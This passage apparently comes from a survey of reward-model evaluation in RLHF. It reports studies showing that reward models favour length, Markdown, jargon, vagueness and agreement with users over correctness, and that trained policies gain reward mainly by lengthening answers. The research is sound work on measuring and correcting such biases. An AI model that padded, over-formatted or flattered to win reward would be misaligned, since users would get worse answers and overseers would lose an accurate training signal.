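On HelpSteer2, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, it was −0.01, effectively zero (the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance). So raters found answers to different prompts about equally helpful on average, while the reward models scored answers to some prompts much higher than answers to others.

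This result does not show that reward models are too sensitive to the prompt or not sensitive enough to the differences between responses, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes the share of variation that lies between prompts without changing any ranking. If two prompts each have two responses, with scores of 1 and 0, the average score is the same for both prompts, so none of the variation lies between them. If we add 10 to both scores for the second prompt, about 99% of the variation lies between prompts, although the gap between the two responses to each prompt is still 1. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that suitable constants can produce any share from 0 up to, but not including, 1 while leaving every gap the same.

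Their own experiments illustrate this. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 pairs with several losses. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| What the loss fits | Between-prompt share | Penalty for a random prompt | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, under the Bradley–Terry model | 0.54 | 2.00 | 75% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.33 | 2.75 | 74% |
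| 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser | 0.13 | 1.95 | 75% |

The first and last models were about equally accurate and equally sensitive to a wrong prompt, but one had four times the between-prompt share of the other. The model trained on ratings had the largest penalty for a random prompt but was slightly less accurate than the others. Noticing an irrelevant answer is therefore a partly separate ability from choosing the better of two relevant ones.

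The human figure may also partly reflect how the ratings were collected. HelpSteer2 raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other and may have rated each relative to the other, which would hide differences between prompts. In the original HelpSteer, where raters scored each response independently, the human share was 0.26. The 18 reward models and AI judges tested on that dataset still had higher shares, from 0.45 to 0.65. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the remaining difference, since correcting for it raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55.

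Most of the variation between prompts remains when the models cannot see the prompt. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, the between-prompt shares on HelpSteer2 were still between 0.44 and 0.59, presumably because answers to the same question have similar subjects and forms. However, the rewards no longer identified which prompts had received good answers. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average reward and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

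That ability helps when developers filter data by reward, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not put different prompts on a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of HelpSteer responses with the highest rewards. These responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted each prompt's typical reward, estimated from 12 other responses. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In a small follow-up, they trained language models on data selected with and without the subtraction and detected no difference, so the benefit for later training is still uncertain.

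## Tests that vary style and correctness separately

Changing the prompt shows whether a reward model's score depends on the request, but not which qualities raise the score among responses that address the request. To identify those qualities, researchers keep the prompt fixed and compare responses that differ in one respect. If adding headings to a wrong answer raises its score, the model rewards headings. If a correct answer scores no higher than a copy with an error added, the model does not penalize that error.

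In one example from *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used an eight-billion-parameter reward model to score three answers to a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence, with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer: the same error, plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

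Correctness added 0.01 to the score, and the extra clause added 0.19. The full benchmark makes this kind of comparison on more than 1,300 prompts.

### Three styles, right and wrong

RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. RewardBench has a related flaw. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that its preferred maths answers often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after an "Answer" heading. To avoid such clues in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate nearly all the right and wrong answers. For chat, they inserted factual errors and had people check them. For maths and code, they sampled answers until one passed an automatic check and one failed.

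GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. The table shows how often one reward model, FsfairX, scored the correct chat answer higher.

| Correct answer | Against a short wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a detailed, formatted wrong answer |
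|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 84% | 4% | 2% |
| Detailed | 99% | 66% | 50% |
| Detailed and formatted | 100% | 80% | 67% |

"Normal" accuracy is the average of the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style (72% here). "Easy" accuracy averages the three in which the correct answer has more detail or formatting (93%), and "hard" accuracy averages the three in which the wrong answer does (19%).

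The 4% and 2% figures overstate the effect of style. The short chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the detailed ones average 350 to 400, and a reader might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a correct one-sentence summary. Comparing two detailed answers is a cleaner test because only the formatting changes. In that comparison, adding Markdown to the wrong answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 50%.

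The highest-ranked model in the original study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The 46.6% is this model's average across the four domains, although the abstract describes it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. Several others in the top 20 scored above 50% on hard comparisons. The model did worst in maths and code, where its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% and 30.7%. Length is a less convincing explanation for these low scores, since even the short maths answers average about 320 tokens, compared with 500 for the detailed ones.

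A scorer that used only style would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. The model's accuracy near 50% on hard comparisons therefore reflects some use of correctness rather than guessing, but correctness did not reliably outweigh style.

High hard accuracy can also mislead, because a general preference for short or plain answers can produce it. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which apparently had this preference, had the best hard accuracy in the top 20, at 69.4%, but only 57.5% on easy comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length bias often raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a model that judges content should do well on all three splits.

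### Scores since 2024

The 46.6% figure is badly out of date. The table gives RM-Bench results from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The last model also trained on pairs that curation had discarded, with the winner and loser swapped.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, from 2024 | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
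| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B, with swapped pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Style lowers the score of the best of these models by only about three points. Reward models can therefore learn to favor correctness over length and formatting, at least on this benchmark.

Size explains part of the improvement. Among the four Qwen3 models, which trained on the same data, hard accuracy rises from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at eight billion, while easy accuracy barely changes. This fits the theoretical prediction that models rely more on polish when they are worse at judging correctness. But size is not enough, because the older 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest Qwen3 model. The two eight-billion-parameter models in the middle of the table also trained on the same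 pairs, yet their hard accuracy differs by 16 points, so something about the base model other than its size must matter.

These models were still among the strongest in 2026. *One Bias After Another* (2026) names Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B as the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. Even the version with swapped pairs scored only 67.8% on that benchmark's precise-instruction questions, its lowest result in six categories. To test for style bias, *BiasReducer* (2026) uses RM-Bench's hard comparisons and a new set of arena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

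### Rewriting a response twice

These experiments need edits that change one thing at a time, and language models are not good at making them. When asked to make a review more positive and change nothing else, GPT-4o nearly always fixes the typos too. A higher reward could then come from the positive tone or the better spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting the response a second time, back to its original tone. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. Suppose the rewards are as follows (the numbers are invented):

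| Version | Tone | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 3.0 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 2.8 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a positive tone is worth 1.0. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the 0.2 difference between them is a better estimate. The other 0.8 came from fixing typos. The method averages the difference between the two rewrites over many responses, some originally positive and some negative.

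Reber and colleagues rewrote HH-RLHF responses twice and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed more than the tone.

The method provably gives an unbiased estimate under two conditions. The unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and they must add to the reward independently of the feature under study. Typo correction probably meets the first condition, but changing length probably does not, because shortening an answer removes facts and lengthening it requires new ones. RM-Bench's short answers have the same weakness, since GPT-4o made them by summarising the detailed ones, and RM-Bench does not correct for it.

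### Five features and human judgments

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they built 100 pairs of responses, one with more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was the standard. The pairs have no built-in correct answer, so the study tests whether reward models' choices match people's, not whether the models detect errors.

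The four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with people least about structure, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. They disagreed more than 50% of the time about jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more often than people did. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'.

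Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because raters also disagree with one another, but random disagreement cannot explain why the models consistently favored jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

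The models could favor lists in 89.5% of the controlled pairs without exaggerating the 65.5% imbalance in the data. A reward model that had learned the imbalance exactly would add about 0.64 to a list's score, since σ(0.64) ≈ 0.655. When two responses are otherwise equal, even a small bonus makes the list score higher every time. The disagreement between models and people over jargon is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because both judged the same pairs.

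To correct the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on added pairs in which only the rejected response had the feature. They made these pairs by taking existing ones in which neither response had the feature, having GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and keeping the original preference label. The table shows how the models' disagreement with the human majority changed after this fine-tuning.

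| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Results got worse for the two features that the models had not overvalued. The models had favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so extra training against these features pushed the models' preferences too far below people's. The new pairs penalize a feature whatever the prompt, so they replace one general preference with its opposite and don't train the model to distinguish when a list is useful.

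### Paraphrases and ordinary differences in length

Two studies suggest that presentation has less influence. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers in which only one met a particular user's needs. They had a language model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. This changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

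But the test paraphrased both answers in each pair, so neither gained an advantage in style. In that respect it is closer to RM-Bench's normal comparisons than to its hard ones. Accuracy was also low to begin with, at 60% to 68%, partly because the models did not see the user's profile. Simple classifiers trained on similar pairs reached 61% to 65% using only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words like "the". A reward model could get much of its accuracy from style differences that paraphrasing does not remove.

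A more sensitive test found larger effects. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that 26 reward models assigned to the correct answer under the Bradley–Terry model, before and after a change to the responses. The figures below are for RM-Bench's chat questions.

| Change to the responses | Models with a significant loss of confidence |
|---|---|
| Translated into another language | 22 of 26 |
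| Key words replaced with synonyms | 20 of 26 |
| Given Markdown structure | 9 of 26 |
| Made longer | 4 of 26 |

Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B scored high on RM-Bench, but it was among the models whose confidence fell after synonym replacement. A model that is robust to changes in length and formatting can evidently still be sensitive to other changes.

The two results on wording can both be right. Confidence can fall without changing which answer wins, and average accuracy stays the same if as many pairs switch from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Replacing key words is more likely to change the meaning than paraphrasing whole sentences. There may be no true synonym for "superposition", for example, so some loss of confidence could be justified.

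Zang and colleagues also found that confidence fell less in maths and code than in chat and safety. This seems odd given the very low hard accuracies in maths and code from 2024. One possible explanation is that a model's confidence in the correct answer can't fall far if it is already low.

The other reassuring result comes from a synthetic training dataset. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B to score five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Length and reward correlated at 0.31. The top-scoring response was the longest of the five 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% if length made no difference, and chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than rejected ones. The researchers reasonably conclude that length was not the main influence on the scores.

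A correlation of 0.31 means that length could account for about 10% of the variation in rewards. Yin and colleagues call this correlation mild, while Bharadwaj and colleagues call a similar one of their own, 0.36, moderately strong. In the PiKa data, one model wrote all five responses to each prompt, which probably kept their lengths similar, so the result is weak evidence about how rewards would change if one response were ten times as long as another. The correlation also doesn't show whether the longer responses deserved their higher scores.

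### Matching votes and finding correct answers

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The benchmark tests the same reward models against human votes and against verified answers. Their summary, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, describes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses. These prompts cover knowledge, maths, science, coding and exact instructions.

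The results below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Picking correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B, with swapped pairs | 79.8% | 87.2% |

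Across the eight older open reward models in the full comparison, agreement with votes barely predicts correctness, with a correlation of only about 0.15. For example, a developer who switched from OffsetBias to Skywork Gemma would have gained four points on votes and lost two on correctness.

Across the eight Skywork V2 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.99. These models share a training method and nearly all their data, so they differ mainly in the base model, and a better base model improves both scores. The older models also differ in their data and methods, and their scores all fall within a few points of one another, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Still, the newer results rule out a basic conflict between the two goals, since the model that best matches voters' preferences is also the best at finding correct answers.

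### What more data and larger models improve

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They then measured the models' loss on three kinds of test.

On adversarial tests, in which the wrong answer looks good but has a planted error or misses the point, all three models improved steadily with more data. On the six objective tests, which have checkable answers, only the largest model improved on every test. The middle one improved slightly on coding and following exact instructions but got worse on harder science and coding questions, and the smallest improved on none. On subjective tests, which compare the models' choices with those of Arena voters, HelpSteer2 raters or GPT-4, more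 data did not help any of the models, and the loss sometimes rose.

Style explains part of the difference. Early in training, length was the largest influence the researchers could measure. The model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. The theory of easy features predicts this order, with the model learning features other than length from the second group. But the model was already using more than length at the start, because otherwise it would have failed on nearly all the pairs in that group.

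The models' choices depended less on style as model size and training data increased, but they were still more closely tied to it than the votes were. Some judges continued to reward style, so a model whose choices depended less on it would agree with them less. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the results changed substantially for Arena voters and GPT-4 but hardly at all for HelpSteer2's trained raters. The adjustment also revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model on most of the subjective tests. More training data still did not help, which the researchers leave as an open question.

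A smaller experiment in the same study bears on whether preferences are general. The researchers trained one seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from across Stack Exchange and another on the same number from only its mathematics board.

| Training data | Agreement with Arena votes | Picking correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9% | 62.0% |

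The model learned as much about everyday chat preferences from votes on maths answers as from votes on every subject, so most of what it learned must apply across tasks. Some of that could be style, but relevance, clarity and care are also useful in any subject. The equal scores on correct answers also suggest that the shared preferences are not all superficial.

Results on subjective tests are not always flat. The Skywork V2 models agreed with Arena votes much more often, probably because of their data. In an early version of that project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Stack Exchange users also vote for what they want from a technical answer, so no number of their votes would teach a model how Arena visitors' preferences differ.

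## Probes of what reward models have learned and memorised

Researchers can study what a trained reward model has learned by analysing its scores on thousands of existing pairs of answers, or its internal activations. This can uncover preferences that nobody thought to test, whereas adding headings to an answer can show only whether headings raise the score. Most of the evidence is correlational, though, and showing that a feature changes the reward requires an intervention.

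### Memorised pairs and learned rules

A reward model may rank a pair correctly because it has learned a rule that covers it, or simply because the pair was in its training data. To tell these apart, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use counterfactual memorisation, which compares models that trained on a pair with models that did not:

memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) after training on the pair − average P(chosen over rejected) without it

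If the two averages are 0.90 and 0.30, memorisation is 0.60. If they are 0.95 and 0.90, it is 0.05, because a general rule already covered the pair. A pair that the models get wrong either way also scores near zero, so the researchers also report the two averages separately.

They trained a one-billion-parameter model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM (58,000 pairs) and 25 of the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). Each pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. All of a user's pairs were included or left out together, so a model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a supposedly unseen one.

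Automatic tools then labelled every response for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, refusal and sycophancy. Verhoeven and colleagues added the datasets' own information about users and models, and trained a small neural network to predict the averages from all of this. The table shows how much of the variation the network explained.

| What the network predicts | PRISM | Community Alignment |
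|---|---|---|
| Probability on pairs seen in training | 56% | 63% |
| Probability on unseen pairs | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation | 39% | 33% |

These percentages do not measure how superficial the reward models are. The datasets' own information predicted more than the 84 features did. None of those features measures whether a response is correct, so the study cannot compare style with correctness. The averages for unseen pairs are also noisy because each comes from only five models, so no set of features could have explained all of their variation.

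### Easy pairs and recognisable writers

The strength of a rater's preference was much more closely related to how well the models fitted a pair they had trained on than to how well they predicted the pair when they had not seen it. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory, because memorisation would be more useful for close or controversial pairs that general rules do not settle.

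Part of the effect may be an artefact. The training loss for PRISM accounted for the strength of each preference, which tends to help with clear-cut pairs. Community Alignment does not record preference strength, so the researchers estimated it from users who had judged the same responses. When those users disagree, the same pair can appear in training with both labels, and a model cannot fit both.

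In PRISM, the most informative fact about a pair was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models never received this information, so they must have inferred it from the text. Their ranking of the 21 models had a rank correlation above 0.8 with users' ranking, and they often predicted the wrong winner on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular model had won.

Verhoeven and colleagues treat model identity as a shortcut that reveals little about human preferences in general, but it may also indicate quality. A rater who always chose the correct answer would favour the more accurate models, and a reward model that recognised those models' writing would be right more often. The shortcut fails when a weaker model happens to be right, or when a policy learns to copy the more accurate models' writing without their accuracy.

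One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so the reward models could not use this shortcut there. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English or choice of topics. Something about how the dataset was assembled had evidently affected what the models learned.

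### Length, compliance and their exceptions

Length and related measures of complexity contributed about twice as much to the results on unseen pairs as on seen pairs. The reward models usually predicted an unseen pair correctly if the winning response was longer or complied with the request. They did worse if the winner was short or refused, and had to memorise such pairs. In PRISM, some of the most heavily memorised pairs had one-word winners. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models overgeneralise from simple features.

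The same pattern would appear in a model that gave length exactly the right weight. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of the time and a model has learned only this. On unseen pairs, it gives the winner a probability of 0.65 when the longer response won and 0.35 when the shorter one did. If training raises both to 0.90, memorisation is 0.25 for pairs the longer response won and 0.55 for the exceptions, where the shorter one won. Heavier memorisation of exceptions therefore shows that a model uses length, but not that it uses length too much. Comparing models with people on controlled pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is a better test of whether it does.

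The training was also unusual in that it ran for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after the first. The peak was 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and accuracy then fell by two or three points. A developer who stopped at the peak would probably get less memorisation. However, the researchers updated only about 2% of the model's parameters, which tends to reduce memorisation.

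A smaller version of the PRISM experiment, run as a check with a three-billion-parameter model, gave results that correlated strongly with the originals. The larger model memorised slightly more and was not much better on unseen pairs. This supports the findings for small models, but many leading open reward models have eight billion parameters or more, and on RM-Bench the larger Skywork models relied much less on style.

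### Intended and unintended features

A simpler approach is to regress a reward model's scores on features of the responses. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied it to the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 label each response for two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 unintended ones, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

r(x, y) = α(pair) + β₁ × feature₁(y) + β₂ × feature₂(y) + … + error

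The term α(pair) absorbs whatever the two responses share, including the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Each β estimates how much a feature adds to the reward with the other features held fixed.

Revel and colleagues compared two small OpenAssistant reward models, one trained on three datasets and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. Adding HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The added preference data made an intended feature more important and a general one less important, which is the opposite of what one would expect if pooled data taught mainly style.

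A feature can have a large coefficient but determine the outcome of few pairs. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4's yes-or-no labels showed no overall difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses. In those pairs, the reward model must have relied on differences too fine for such labels to capture, or on other features.

The model trained on HH-RLHF still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, including 8% of pairs that the other model had ranked correctly. Many of these apparent errors may be faults in the labels. Where GPT-4 preferred one response, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. However, GPT-4 and the two reward models could also agree because they share a bias.

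In a test of tone's effect, another model rewrote 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. When a rejected response became more positive, the odds of a new error rose by about 12%, so tone had a real but small effect.

### When a model contains information it does not use

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some feature of a text from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes from the text. If a probe can distinguish long responses from short ones, the activations contain information about length, but the reward may not depend on length.

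The final layer of a reward model shows why. It usually multiplies a list of activations h by a list of weights w, so that r = w·h. Let p be the direction in which a feature varies, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from the activations changes the reward as follows:

new reward = r − (p·h) × (w·p)

The first factor, p·h, is how much of the feature the response has, which a probe measures. The second, w·p, is how strongly the final layer responds to that feature. Suppose the feature is length, and the probe gives 4 for a long response and 1 for a short one. If w·p is 0.5, length adds 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 to the reward gap. If w·p is 0, length adds nothing, even though the probe still separates the two responses.

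High accuracy does not show which features are important either. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a small reward model on the activations of an ordinary language model, using the 256 directions along which preferred and rejected responses differed most. It reached 93.6% accuracy on pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 90.7% for random directions. Information that separates true answers from false ones was evidently spread widely through the activations, so the success of the selected directions is weak evidence of which features a reward model would use.

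### Removing a direction

*One Bias After Another* uses this kind of removal, called probe nulling, to test five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older OpenAssistant model. The researchers find a feature's direction by subtracting the average activations for texts without the feature from the average for texts with it. They then remove that direction from the activations and score the result with the model's final layer.

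In the length test, a language model expanded correct solutions to school maths problems from about 170 words to nearly 480 without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one of about 180 words.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Expanded correct solution | Expanded, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
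| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and chose the longer solution. The newer models favoured shorter solutions, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length. Someone may prefer a short solution to a school problem, but only if it is correct. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in four of the five models and hardly changed the newer models' accuracy on concise solutions, so they had been using length separately from correctness.

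Length matters less when the candidates are ordinary responses. The researchers scored 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.32 when all responses were pooled, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the apparent preference for length therefore came from differences between prompts, which do not affect rankings. On school maths, removing the length direction raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, so length did not explain why they selected wrong solutions.

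The effect of hedging was more general, as all five models penalised answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when only the correct answer began this way. Removing one direction nearly eliminated the penalty.

Removing the direction also showed that Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B had information about whether it could identify a correct answer, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden this information. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model originally scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the questions where it could otherwise identify that answer as correct, and on 98.6% of those where it could not. With the direction removed, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%.

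All five models also had position bias, a preference for answers at a certain place in a list. Nulling reduced it in only some of them.

### Biases that resist removal

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. The researchers chose questions that each reward model could answer, then added a wrong answer to the user's message as a suggestion. The models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. For Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B on one set of reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had been getting wrong, it also lowered how often a correct suggestion helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

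Whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right, and subtracting a fixed direction cannot account for this. Simple classifiers also had difficulty telling good agreement from bad in the activations, with AUCs ranging from 0.49 (no better than guessing) to 0.77.

A direction that looks like pure bias can also contain useful information. In another test, the researchers attached low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between reward models favouring high confidence and when they could identify the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B.

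*One Bias After Another* also classes sensitivity to model style as resistant to removal. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than of other language models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Averaged over the ten language models tested, correlations were only about 0.1 in size. As with model identity in PRISM, some of this could reflect quality. The evidence that style resists removal is weaker than the evidence for agreement. Removing one direction lowered a classifier's score for detecting style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, about as low as for hedging.

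### Reward models with named features

Probing leaves a gap between what a model contains and what it uses, and a different design can close it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues applied to human labels, inside the reward model itself. Halfway through a Llama model, it converts the activations into tens of thousands of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those that are active:

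r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Here z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its learned weight. Any active feature with a non-zero weight affects the reward by a known amount. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features based on texts that activated them. Some of the published examples are below.

| GPT-4o's description | Weight (ten-thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 |
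| General advice | +7.6 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 |
| Guidance and support | +3.6 |
| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.5 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 |

Several of these features concern content, which counts against the idea that reward models learn only style. But a feature affects a ranking only if it changes one response's score more than the other's, and a calculation feature may raise the scores of a right and a wrong solution equally, since both contain calculations. Two of the sample texts for the numerical feature appear to answer the same heat problem, one with 2,508 joules and the other with 2,496. At least one must be wrong, yet the feature is active for both, so it seems to detect whether a text contains a calculation rather than whether the calculation is correct.

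The features for harm are better evidence, because one response to a dangerous request may give instructions while another refuses. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most closely linked to safe responses. This raised the rewards for preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed other rewards.

The descriptions need some caution. When Verhoeven and colleagues applied a similar autoencoder to PRISM and Community Alignment, they struggled to reproduce the features Movva and colleagues had found, and many of their own features were near duplicates. A few published examples also can't show how much of the reward comes from content and how much from style.

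A comparison on RewardBench 2 gives some idea of what the features contribute. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 68.4% overall, from 96.0% to 88.2% on staying on topic, and from 68.5% to 65.7% on factual questions. In maths, the random layer did slightly better (64.5% against 63.9%), so the calculation features do not seem to have helped the model recognise correct solutions.

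## What models trained on these rewards learn to do

The earliest detailed comparisons of models before and after preference training measured answer length and simulated approval. Later ones also measured correctness and how well people used the answers.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets:

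- WebGPT, 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions
- Stack, 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes
- RLCD, 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies with synthetic labels

Each dataset had its own reward model, so the study is about preference training in general and not about pooling.

Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate other improvements from the effect of length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The rest came from moving to longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty,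 which limited how far training could move the model. Gains within bands then made up 15% of the total on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

In the original WebGPT labels, the longer answer won about 56% of comparisons. The reward model favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, length and reward correlated at 0.72, and nearly all of the policy's reward gain came with extra length.

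Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest at the target length. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred each method's answers to those of the starting model, which had been trained only on example answers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
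| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
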